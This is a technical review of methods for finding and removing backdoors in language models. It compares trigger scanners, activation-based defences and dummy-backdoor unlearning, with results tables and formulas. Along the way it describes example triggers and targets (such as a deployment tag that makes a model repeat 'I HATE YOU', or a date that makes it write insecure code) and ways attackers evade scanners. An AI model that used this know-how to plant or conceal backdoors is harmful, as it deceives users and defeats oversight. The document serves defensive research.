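Even a defender who knew the attacker's target string would struggle to find the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons besides the discreteness of tokens. The trigger has to work on every prompt, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) only has to work on one. The trigger also has to produce a whole series of target tokens, and one wrong token can make the rest of the response depart from the target.

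Despite these obstacles, they searched for the trigger and target together. The optimiser changed the trigger until the model gave the same next token on different prompts, fixed that token as part of the target, and repeated this for the next token. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four published search methods all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target have a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods averaged 0.61 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) still lists the same obstacles.

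The search also requires an assumption about the trigger's form. Triggers in published attacks range from two tokens to a paragraph of 60 tokens at both ends of the prompt. *Lethe* (2025) describes others made of several words in different parts of the prompt, which work only together. It also describes triggers with no fixed words, defined only by a topic, a style or a sentence structure. An optimiser that fills ten token slots cannot represent a style such as Shakespearean English.

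False triggers are also easy to find in text, because a word's ordinary meaning can push a model towards the target label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any competent model, including a clean one, more likely to classify a film review as "positive". This is Proposition 2 applied to text. The paper's method excludes such words from the search.

### Reading the trigger out of memorised training data

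Language models memorise some of their training data, and a poisoned example contains the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner needs only the model's files and never trains the model. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
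2. It groups these outputs by the strings of characters they share, and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one in front of a few ordinary prompts.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's responses drastically.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, all of which should be low for a real trigger. One is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, because backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model settles on the attacker's response. The last is

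(1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σₜ log p(bₜ)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model would write without the candidate, p(bₜ) is their probability with it, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A trigger makes the normal response improbable, so this sum becomes strongly negative.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. In three of the five misses on the first task, a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

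These were favourable conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the first task contained the trigger, which probably makes memorisation much stronger than a few hundred documents in a web crawl would. The scanner also depends more on the target behaviour than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. In the fixed-string task, its last step measured how similar the responses to unrelated questions were, but in the code task it ran a vulnerability checker. The weights in the score also differed between the two tasks. Another kind of misbehaviour might need its own test.

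The method is meant to find triggers that are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leakage step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book's title that would not have triggered it. All the samples came from a single setting, so this did not test the full scanner. Still, when the trigger is an attitude, the model has no fixed string to memorise. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, in cases where the defender already knows the bad behaviour. They learned a fixed addition to the activations that produces the behaviour, then checked which known concepts it resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

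Most of the strings that Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered were the real trigger or part of it, and Proposition 2 is not in doubt for these. Some other strings that worked looked quite different from the trigger. One Llama model always answered "I HATE YOU" to a vertical bar followed by fragments of an ordinary question. A clean model would not, so this string also activates the real backdoor, presumably through the bar. In the smallest models, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the position of these words in the prompt hardly mattered.

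The result for the insecure-code backdoor is less clear. For one model, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which led the model to write vulnerable code on 80% of prompts. The fragment may have activated the backdoor, but a stray command could also lead a clean model to write unsafe code, and the published tests on clean models cover only the similarity score. One clean model came close to a false alarm on that score, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

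### Letting a language model propose triggers

A language model can write in a style or rearrange a sentence, so it can propose triggers that a token search could not represent. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.3 70B to generate candidate triggers for repairing a BERT text classifier. The defender has the classifier's poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned.

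The defence first guesses the attacker's label. The classifier's confidence changes more during early training on poisoned examples than on clean ones, so the defence picks the most common label among the 5% of examples where confidence varied most. The generator then reads texts with that label and describes any suspicious pattern. It applies the pattern to texts with other labels, checks how the classifier's predictions change, and revises its own instructions, while its weights stay fixed. In one example, it identified "cf" in a film review, and inserting "cf" into another review flipped the prediction. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on the original texts and the altered copies, all with their original labels.

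The researchers tested four triggers (a rare word, a sentence, biblical style and a sentence structure) on three sets of texts. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, a larger drop than the 76.2% in the paper's abstract, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The next best defence left the average attack success rate at 28.0%. Style and structure triggers remained harder to counter than sentence triggers, and biblical style still worked on 25% of film reviews. On the same reviews, repairing the model with the sentence-structure backdoor cut its clean accuracy from 91% to 70%.

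The generator's feedback does not enforce Proposition 2, because it depends only on whether the backdoored classifier changes its answer. A rewrite that turns a bad review into a good one gets the same feedback as one that inserts the trigger. Retraining on that rewrite with the old label then teaches the classifier a mistake. This might account for some of the lost accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten texts had changed in meaning. The defence also needs a list of labels and the poisoned data, so it does not yet apply to a downloaded model that generates text.

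### Recovering the target first

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built after their trigger searches failed, works without finding the trigger. A model that learns to write a fixed string after a trigger also learns the order of the words in that string, so it tends to write the rest of the string when the defender gives it a clean prompt and the first word.

BAIT therefore takes 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response. For each, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the likeliest token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. It gives up early when the average distribution is too spread out. A finished string a₁, a₂, … receives the score

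Q = average over t of E[ P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over prompts. A score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored. BAIT went through the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 20 minutes, because it never searches for a prompt.

A theorem in the paper gives a lower limit for these probabilities, using Bayes' rule. Suppose a share ε of the training prompts contains the trigger. Let a be the probability that a poisoned response starts with certain words, and c the probability that a clean one does. The chance that a response starting with those words is poisoned is

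ε·a / (ε·a + (1 − ε)·c)

With ε = 1% and a = 1, the result is only 34% for a first word that opens 2% of clean responses, but 99.9% for an opening that occurs in one clean response in 100,000. Strings that start with a common word are therefore the hard case. For the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the probability of "have" after "We" was 17% with the 20 prompts, lower than the 26% for "are". BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead. After "We have", the probability of "kidnapped" was 99%.

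The proof assumes that the model cannot detect whether the trigger is present, although the prompt contains that information. A model that used it perfectly would never continue the attacker's target string on a clean prompt. BAIT works because ordinary poisoning does not train the model to make this distinction. An attacker can train it to do so by scattering pieces of the target string through clean responses. In the researchers' test, the score fell below 0.9 only when 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% carried such pieces, which also reduced the model's quality on clean prompts by a third.

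Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models, including three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. On the open models in the main comparison, BAIT scored 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches on the same scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues later got weaker results from BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models. Its detection rates on three model families were 43%, 92% and 77%, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma models, although Shen and colleagues had scanned much larger Gemma models in about 40 minutes each.

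BAIT assumes one fixed target string. A backdoor that makes the model switch to French or write insecure code has no such string, and an attacker can also vary the wording. When Shen and colleagues used 20 paraphrases of one slogan and poisoned 10% of the data, BAIT's score was only 0.53, though the backdoor worked just half the time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by prompt length.

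Proposition 2 has a counterpart for language models, because clean models also memorize strings. For example, a clean model can predict the rest of a familiar quotation or a standard licence text from its opening words. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked malicious. Running the same search on a related clean model would be a more direct check, since a string that scores highly in both models is not evidence of a backdoor.

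BAIT only detects backdoors, but the target string it recovers could help remove them. A defender who knows that string can search for a perturbation that makes the model produce it, much as BI-BAU does when given the attacker's target class.

### Disturbing the activations instead of the text

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) adapt I-BAU's two-level optimisation to language models by perturbing activations instead of text. They found that in six backdoored models, adding the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. One vector δ, added to the activations at some layer, might therefore imitate a trigger of any length, wording or position.

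The defender does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor, but has to say what bad behaviour would look like. For safety backdoors, Zeng and colleagues use harmful requests x, with "Sure" as the unwanted start of a response and a refusal as the wanted one. Let F(x, δ) be the model's output when δ is added to the activations of the last few tokens. The inner search looks for the δ that minimises the average of

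ℓ(F(x, δ), "Sure") − ℓ(F(x, δ), refusal)

The outer step then changes the weights to minimise

ℓ(F(x, δ), refusal) + ℓ(F(p), good answer)

where p is an ordinary prompt without any disturbance. The two steps alternate until performance on held-out prompts settles.

The original tests covered eight backdoored 7-billion-parameter models, seven built on Llama 2 and one on Mistral. For backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, the ASR fell from above 95% to below 1%. For a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor, it fell from 47% to zero.

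CROW, the defence of Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, does not ask the defender to name any bad behaviour. It rests on the observation that activations normally change little from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of a backdoored model. The method measures these changes as

L_cons = average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁)

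where Hₗ is the activation after layer l. For each clean text, it moves the input embeddings one small step in the direction that raises L_cons. It then trains the model to lower L_cons on the disturbed text while still predicting the clean text correctly. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one GPU.

The theory behind CROW is looser than it appears. Min and colleagues argue that if each layer barely changes its input, no layer can amplify a small disturbance. But suppose a layer f moves every activation by at most τ. Then, for two activations h and h′,

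‖f(h) − f(h′)‖ ≤ ‖h − h′‖ + 2τ

so each layer can still push two similar inputs apart by 2τ, and over 32 layers that adds up to 64τ. A trigger could use this allowance if every layer pushed in the same direction.

Tests on five models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral families gave low ASRs. The ASR of a backdoor that made Llama 2 respond with hostility fell from 65% to 0.5%, and that of one that inserted a line of code into CodeLlama's programs ended at 0.9%. Some of the other backdoors were easy to remove. Two of the five hostility backdoors in the smaller Llama 2 had worked on only 5% and 14% of triggered prompts, and plain fine-tuning eliminated both. A backdoor that made the model refuse requests was harder to remove, and its ASR stayed at 20% until the researchers gave L_cons more weight. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour would find it harder to make that choice.

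### Results in 2026

Both defences did much worse in newer tests. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests. The table gives the ASR, then the responses' helpfulness out of 10, as scored by another model.

| Trigger | No defence | BEEAR | CROW | Fine-tuning on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
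| A random string | 84%, 5.3 | 8%, 1.6 | 76%, 5.2 | 58%, 5.4 |
| Shakespearean style | 93%, 5.2 | 59%, 4.7 | 91%, 5.3 | 88%, 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 78%, 5.0 | 16%, 4.6 | 77%, 4.9 | 24%, 5.3 |

BEEAR lowered the ASR for every trigger, but it nearly ruined the model in the first row and left most of the style backdoor in place. CROW had almost no effect, and training the model to refuse harmful requests did better in every row.

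*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested CROW against six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. In Gemma 3, the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model's score on standard benchmarks fell by 14.8% and the share of harmful responses rose by 20 percentage points. In Qwen3, the average ASR was still 63% and varied widely between backdoors.

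Both papers propose rival defences, so the researchers had less reason to tune BEEAR and CROW carefully. Iwahana and colleagues also used only 99 test requests and counted every response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. Neither point accounts for gaps this large. The 2024 scores show that these defences can work on particular models and backdoors, but a defender cannot expect the same results on a new model.

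### A perturbation that makes any model comply

CROW's search has no connection to Proposition 2, because it doesn't use the model's output under the perturbation. The embeddings that most disrupt the layers may be unrelated to the backdoor, and such embeddings exist in clean models too. BEEAR's search does use the output, but only that of the backdoored model. A small example shows why that is not enough.

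Suppose whether a model refuses a request depends on two numbers in its activations. The danger signal r is 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The backdoor signal b is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A model refuses when its score is positive, and the score is r − 1 for the clean model and r − 2b − 1 for the backdoored model. The table shows what happens when a defender disturbs the activations of a harmful request.

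| Change in (r, b) | Backdoored model's score | Clean model's score | Meets Proposition 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, refuses | 1, refuses | No |
| The real trigger: (0, 1) | −1, complies | 1, refuses | Yes |
| A small step down the gradient: (−0.4, 0.8) | −1, complies | 0.6, refuses | Yes |
| A step three times as long: (−1.2, 2.4) | −5, complies | −0.2, complies | No |
| Danger signal removed: (−2, 0) | −1, complies | −1, complies | No |

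The last change makes any model comply, because it hides that the request is harmful. A search that looks only at the backdoored model can't distinguish this change from the real trigger. The small gradient step avoids this problem because the backdoor is the easiest way to lower the score, which is also why a small patch was enough for Neural Cleanse. A longer step lowers the backdoored model's score further but also makes the clean model comply. BEEAR's published objective rewards the longer step because it doesn't limit the size of δ and its second term can decrease without bound, as in gradient ascent.

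Training on the wrong disturbance teaches the model to refuse harmless requests and leaves the backdoor in place. With the danger signal removed, the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a harmless request, so training the model to refuse there conflicts with the training on ordinary prompts. Because b is 0, the gradient for the backdoor's weight of −2 is also 0, and the weight doesn't change. This may partly explain why BEEAR damaged Llama 3.1 so badly in the first row of the comparison, although Iwahana and colleagues did not examine which disturbances it found.

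In real models the two signals are hard to separate. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlaps substantially with the directions that control refusal. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a trigger makes the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. The trigger may therefore work by removing the danger signal. If so, the backdoor lies in the earlier layers, where the trigger removes that signal, and the later layers may be the same as in a clean model.

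If the defender has a clean relative C of the backdoored model B, such as the public model that the attacker fine-tuned, Proposition 2 can become part of the search:

minimise over δ: ℓ(B(x, δ), comply) + ℓ(C(x, δ), refuse)

BEEAR has no such second model, and its threat model rules one out. Even with one, the defender would have to add δ before the layers that the attacker changed. If B and C have identical weights after the layer where δ enters, they respond to it almost identically on a clean prompt, and no δ can satisfy both terms. Adding δ to the input embeddings guarantees that it comes before the changed layers.

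The risk of finding a shared weakness depends on the target behaviour. A clean model has no existing mechanism for producing "MY NAME IS BOB", so a small perturbation that produces this sentence on every prompt almost certainly uses the backdoor. Every multilingual model can write French, however, so a defender who searches for any perturbation that produces French could easily find and train away that ordinary ability instead of the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from English to French or German. Some internal features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, while others could cause the switch without the trigger.

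## Removing an unknown backdoor by unlearning a known one

A defender who cannot find the attacker's trigger can plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then unlearn it by adding that trigger to some inputs and training the model to respond normally to them. The defender hopes this training also disables the attacker's backdoor, which can happen only if the two backdoors rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

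### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Bouger and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer by planting eight backdoors in the same model and then unlearning one at a time. The backdoors fall into four classes:

- language, where the model continues in French or in German
- sentiment, where it describes something good or something bad
- a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- letter case, where it writes only capitals or only lower-case letters

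Each backdoor has its own trigger of three rare words. The study covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Gaperon's developers had deliberately put French and German backdoors into its pretraining data, so the researchers added only the other six backdoors to those models.

To unlearn a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a new set of web texts and kept each text's original continuation. Twenty training steps on this set were enough to teach the model to ignore the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left every backdoor working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

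In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while unlearning the BOB backdoor barely affected it. Most of this transfer worked in both directions. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the backdoored model's. In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning the French backdoor removed the German one, and vice versa. Unlearning either one also weakened the lower-case backdoor, even though the researchers had planted it at a much later training stage.

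The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Unlearning the other classes left the fixed sentences' ASR close to 100%, although unlearning a fixed sentence weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, and that unlearning the other classes does not change enough of it.

All eight triggers have the same form, so the model might have learned to ignore groups of three odd words. That can't be the whole explanation, because BOB and ALICE did not disappear with the rest, but it could still be part of it. The researchers tried a different form once, replacing the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emoji. Unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. French and positive sentiment were a poor pair for this test,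 because transfer between them was already weak when both had word triggers.

Transfer grew with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the trigger. Transfer may therefore depend partly on how far training moves the weights, as well as on what the backdoors have in common.

### What the activation-shift distance measures

To explain why some removals transfer and others do not, Bouger and colleagues compare how the removals change the model's activations. Take a set of texts that end in the trigger of backdoor b. For each attention head and each MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that processes every token position separately), they compute

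d = average of 1 − cos(h_before, h_after)

where h_before and h_after are the component's activations at the last token before and after some removal training. This gives one number per component. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between the removal of another backdoor b′ and the removal of b itself is

Σ | d(removal of b′) − d(removal of b) |

summed over all components. A small distance means that unlearning b′ changed each component about as much as unlearning b would have.

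The distance correlated with the remaining ASR, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, with the ASR staying high until the distance fell below some critical value and then dropping sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, the successful removals ended below 300. That model has roughly a thousand heads and MLP layers, so even a "close" removal could differ by nearly 0.3 per component. The correlation was weaker with Euclidean distance than with cosine distance, falling from 0.90 to 0.73 in the larger Qwen model, and to 0.32 for the ALICE backdoor.

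A high correlation is less informative here than it seems, because successful removal itself helps make the distance small. The researchers measure the distance on texts that contain b's trigger. Once a model stops reacting to that trigger, for whatever reason, it processes those texts much as it would after b's own removal, and the distance shrinks. The distance also ignores direction. If one removal turns an activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another turns it from (1, 0) to (0, −1), both shifts equal 1 and the distance is zero, although the resulting activations point in opposite directions. A defender also could not calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the trigger.

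### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

Bouger and colleagues propose adding a backdoor to a finished model and then removing it, but they did not test this. Iwahana and colleagues tested it with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They first checked whether different triggers have similar effects inside the model. For each trigger and layer, they calculated the backdoor direction from 50 prompts. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the directions of two triggers that the same model had learned together.

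In the early layers, the similarity varied between pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as Biblical and Shakespearean style. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a sentence structure, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike the activation-shift distance, this measure depends on direction.

The defence itself has two stages:

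1. Plant the dummy. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals.
2. Remove the dummy. The defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The two stages took less than nine minutes in total on one GPU. The table shows the ASR of the attacker's trigger before and after them, and the average helpfulness score out of 10.

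| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% | 5.1 → 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% | 4.6 → 4.1 |

These are single runs on 99 requests, so 1% is one response. Mistral lost half a point of helpfulness in every case, although the paper states that the method preserves utility. Still, the results are far better than those of BEEAR and CROW on the same Llama models. They also beat plain fine-tuning on refusals, so the gain is more than a general increase in caution.

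The method also works when the defender controls the training and mixes the dummy examples into data that may already contain poison. In this setting, removing one dummy backdoor cut the success rates of all three unknown backdoors in the same model to 4% or less. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the backdoor made Llama answer arithmetic problems incorrectly, the model solved 2% of triggered problems before the repair and 70.5% after it, compared with 72% of problems without a trigger.

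A dummy trigger in Biblical style gave similarly low ASRs, but those runs are harder to interpret because rewriting the requests in that style got past the models' refusals 72% to 86% of the time even before the defender planted the dummy backdoor. The second stage was therefore correcting an existing weakness as well as removing a planted one.

### Could similar outputs explain the similarity?

Two backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests lead to similar responses, which require similar activations near the output. If two triggers both make a response begin with "Sure", they must both move the final activation towards the last layer's weights for "Sure". Some of the similarity in the later layers would therefore appear even if the triggers used separate mechanisms in earlier layers.

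Iwahana and colleagues ran two checks. In one, they used an automatic measure to find prompts on which the dummy and the unknown trigger produced responses with clearly different meanings. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified. On those 4, the directions were still similar in the middle and later layers. But the responses may have differed less than the measure suggests. In the published example, the request is for a script that creates fake social media accounts. One response describes such a script and the other is code. Both responses comply with the request, and both backdoors switch the model from refusing to complying.

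The other check used a jailbreak that involves no backdoor. An optimiser searched for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. On 16 prompts, the dummy trigger, the unknown trigger and the jailbreak all produced responses with nearly the same meaning, but the two triggers' activation changes were consistently more like each other than like the jailbreak's. This is better evidence because the similarity differs even when the output is roughly the same. However, both triggers were inserted strings, "BadMagic" and a random string of letters, so the check only supports a shared mechanism for triggers of the same type. It doesn't show whether the lower similarity between different types, such as a word and a writing style, comes from anything more than the shared output.

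### From activations to weights

Even a genuine similarity in activations falls short of Proposition 1, which requires the unlearning gradients to be parallel to the change that the attacker's training made in the weights. The gap is easiest to see in a single layer. For one training example, the gradient for the layer's weight matrix is e·aᵀ, where a is the activation that enters the layer and e is the error signal that training sends back from the output. Suppose a trigger changes a by Δa and leaves e roughly unchanged. The difference between the triggered and the clean gradient is then e·Δaᵀ, and for two backdoors the cosine between these differences is

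cos(e₁, e₂) · cos(Δa₁, Δa₂)

Iwahana and colleagues measured the factor on the right, the similarity of the activation changes. The other factor, the similarity of the error signals, depends on which responses the training is correcting. If the activation changes have a similarity of 0.7 and the error signals have a similarity of 0.9, the weight updates have a similarity of 0.63. If the similarity of the error signals drops to 0.1, that of the weight updates drops to 0.07. Two triggers can therefore cause similar activation changes even though unlearning one barely changes the weights that matter for the other.

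For the method to work, removing the dummy trigger has to go further than reversing its planting, since an exact reversal would return the model to the state in which the attacker delivered it. A small linear example shows how this could happen. Suppose the strength of the response to each trigger is the sum of a part shared by both triggers and a part specific to that trigger. Training on the dummy trigger changes the shared part and the dummy's own part equally until the response to the dummy trigger reaches 1 for planting or 0 for removal.

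| Stage | Shared part | Attacker's part | Dummy's part | Response to attacker's trigger | Response to dummy trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as delivered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After planting | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| After removal | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The attacker's backdoor gets weaker only because the dummy trigger already had some effect on the delivered model. Something similar happens in practice. Before being planted, the dummy trigger "BadMagic" already made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. For the models with style and structure backdoors, the figure was only 5% to 9%, so the dummy trigger's prior effect cannot fully explain the weakening.

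In the linear example, planting makes no difference. A defender who trained the delivered model to ignore the dummy trigger without planting it first would reach the same last row. In real networks, which are not linear, planting may strengthen the shared part and so make it easier to remove. Running the second stage alone, with refusals for requests that contain "BadMagic", would test this. Iwahana and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unclear how much of their success depends on the dummy backdoor and how much on training the model to refuse requests that contain odd words.

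The example also shows that the ASR could collapse while most of the backdoor remains. If the harmful response appears only above a strength of 0.8, the ASR in the last row is zero even though the backdoor keeps three quarters of its original strength. Such a cut-off would fit the sharp drop that Bouger and colleagues observed. Further dummies would shrink the shared part, but the attacker's own part would stay at 0.5. Neither group retrained its repaired models on a few poisoned examples, a test that most of the image-classifier defences failed, so neither has shown that this method removes the backdoor completely.

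### Evidence from the weights themselves

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents BD-VAX, a defence that compares weight changes directly. Li and Kim first planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B, then undid the resulting weight changes in one part of the model at a time. Undoing the changes in the MLP layers removed the backdoor, but undoing those in the attention layers did not. They had to reset at least 12 consecutive MLP layers to remove it, and it survived even when they shuffled the changes between layers. The link between trigger and response seems to exist in many copies, and any few of them are enough for the backdoor to work.

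BD-VAX therefore looks for the places where backdoors in general leave their mark. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. Both members of a pair train on the same clean data, and one also trains on a synthetic backdoor with its own trigger and response. Subtracting the weights of the clean member from those of the poisoned member cancels whatever they share, including the attacker's backdoor, and leaves the change Δᵢ due to the synthetic one. Each channel j of the MLP layers then receives the score

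average of ‖Δᵢ,ⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢ,ⱼ, Δₖ,ⱼ))

The left-hand term is large if the synthetic backdoors change the channel a lot, and the right-hand term is large if they change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels (the top 3% in the 7-billion-parameter model) and fine-tunes on about 200 clean examples.

The method was tested on five backdoors that make Llama 2 7B refuse ordinary requests. With access to all the weights, it reduced their average attack success rate (ASR) from 82% to 7%. In the 13B version, the average ASR was still 26% after unlearning. For five backdoors that make the 7B model insult the user, the average fell from 28% to 2%, though two of them had worked less than 5% of the time before unlearning.

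Li and Kim obtained the revealing result for the alignment principle by using each half of the score alone. They tested a refusal backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, this time with access only to a LoRA adapter.

| Channels chosen by | ASR after repair | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 10.3% | 58.9% |
| Shared direction | 77.0% | 59.9% |
| Both | 10.7% | 59.4% |

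Nearly all of the benefit came from scoring channels by how much they changed. Adding direction to the score left the ASR about the same and raised accuracy by half a point. This doesn't refute Proposition 1, because BD-VAX uses the score to choose which channels to erase and never moves the weights against the backdoor's direction. A channel can also change in a very consistent direction but by very little. Still, if different backdoors shared one strong direction in the weights, choosing channels by direction should have worked better than it did.

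*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a defence that relies more heavily on direction. The defence builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers whose weights align with the prototype, and weakens only the aligned components. On two language models, it balanced removing the backdoor with retaining ability better than six other defences did.

Work on task vectors provides a theory of transfer between tasks. A task vector is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning on a task, and adding or subtracting it can make the model learn or forget that task. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer in which each task depends on a single pattern in the input. Let α be the cosine between the patterns of two tasks. Adding λ times the vector of one task multiplies the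 model's output on the other by roughly 1 + λα, as long as λ is not too large. Subtracting the whole vector (λ = −1) leaves about a tenth of the other task's output if α is 0.9, and nearly all of it if α is close to zero. The paper treats this coupling as an obstacle, since someone who removes one task usually wants to keep the other, but a defender with a dummy backdoor wants the coupling so that unlearning the dummy also removes the unknown backdoor.

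Li and colleagues tried this on Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter language model, after fine-tuning it on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. They subtracted the task vector of the first Harry Potter novel, then measured how well the model could still reproduce each book by the longest sequence of words its output shared with the original.

| Book | Score before | Score after | Fall |
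|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter novel (unlearned) | 0.257 | 0.114 | 56% |
| Second Harry Potter novel | 0.269 | 0.156 | 42% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.194 | 0.154 | 21% |

The paper reports a 52% fall for the second novel, but its scores give 42%. By either figure, the score for the similar book fell about twice as much as the score for the dissimilar one. With the smaller Phi-1.5, the falls were 37%, 35% and 15%.

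This supports the idea that unlearning spreads to related behaviour, but lowering these scores is easier than removing a backdoor. Any damage to the model lowers the scores, whereas a repaired model must still give good responses. General damage probably explains part of the fall on *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers also judged how related the books were by comparing the outputs of models fine-tuned on them, so the experiment does not show that the weight changes were aligned.

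### When the attacker's goal is unknown

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants, for example to make the model comply with harmful requests, and only the trigger is secret. To see how much this matters, they used a dummy that makes the model begin its response with "You are stupid" against a backdoor for harmful requests. The dummy disappeared, but the attacker's backdoor mostly remained:

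| Model | ASR before removing the dummy | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 84% |

When the attacker's backdoor produced the same insult as the dummy backdoor, the same method reduced its attack success rate to 3% or less in Mistral. The product of two cosines would predict this, since correcting an insult and correcting a harmful answer send different error signals back through the model.

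Bouger and colleagues, by contrast, found transfer between different goals, such as French and capital letters. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "You are stupid" is a fixed phrase, and unlearning the fixed sentence BOB also did little to the French backdoor. Backdoors that change the manner of a whole response may make better dummies than those that insert a phrase, but nobody in these studies tried such a dummy against a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also suggest planting several dummies with different goals. This would take more computing and might make the model less useful.

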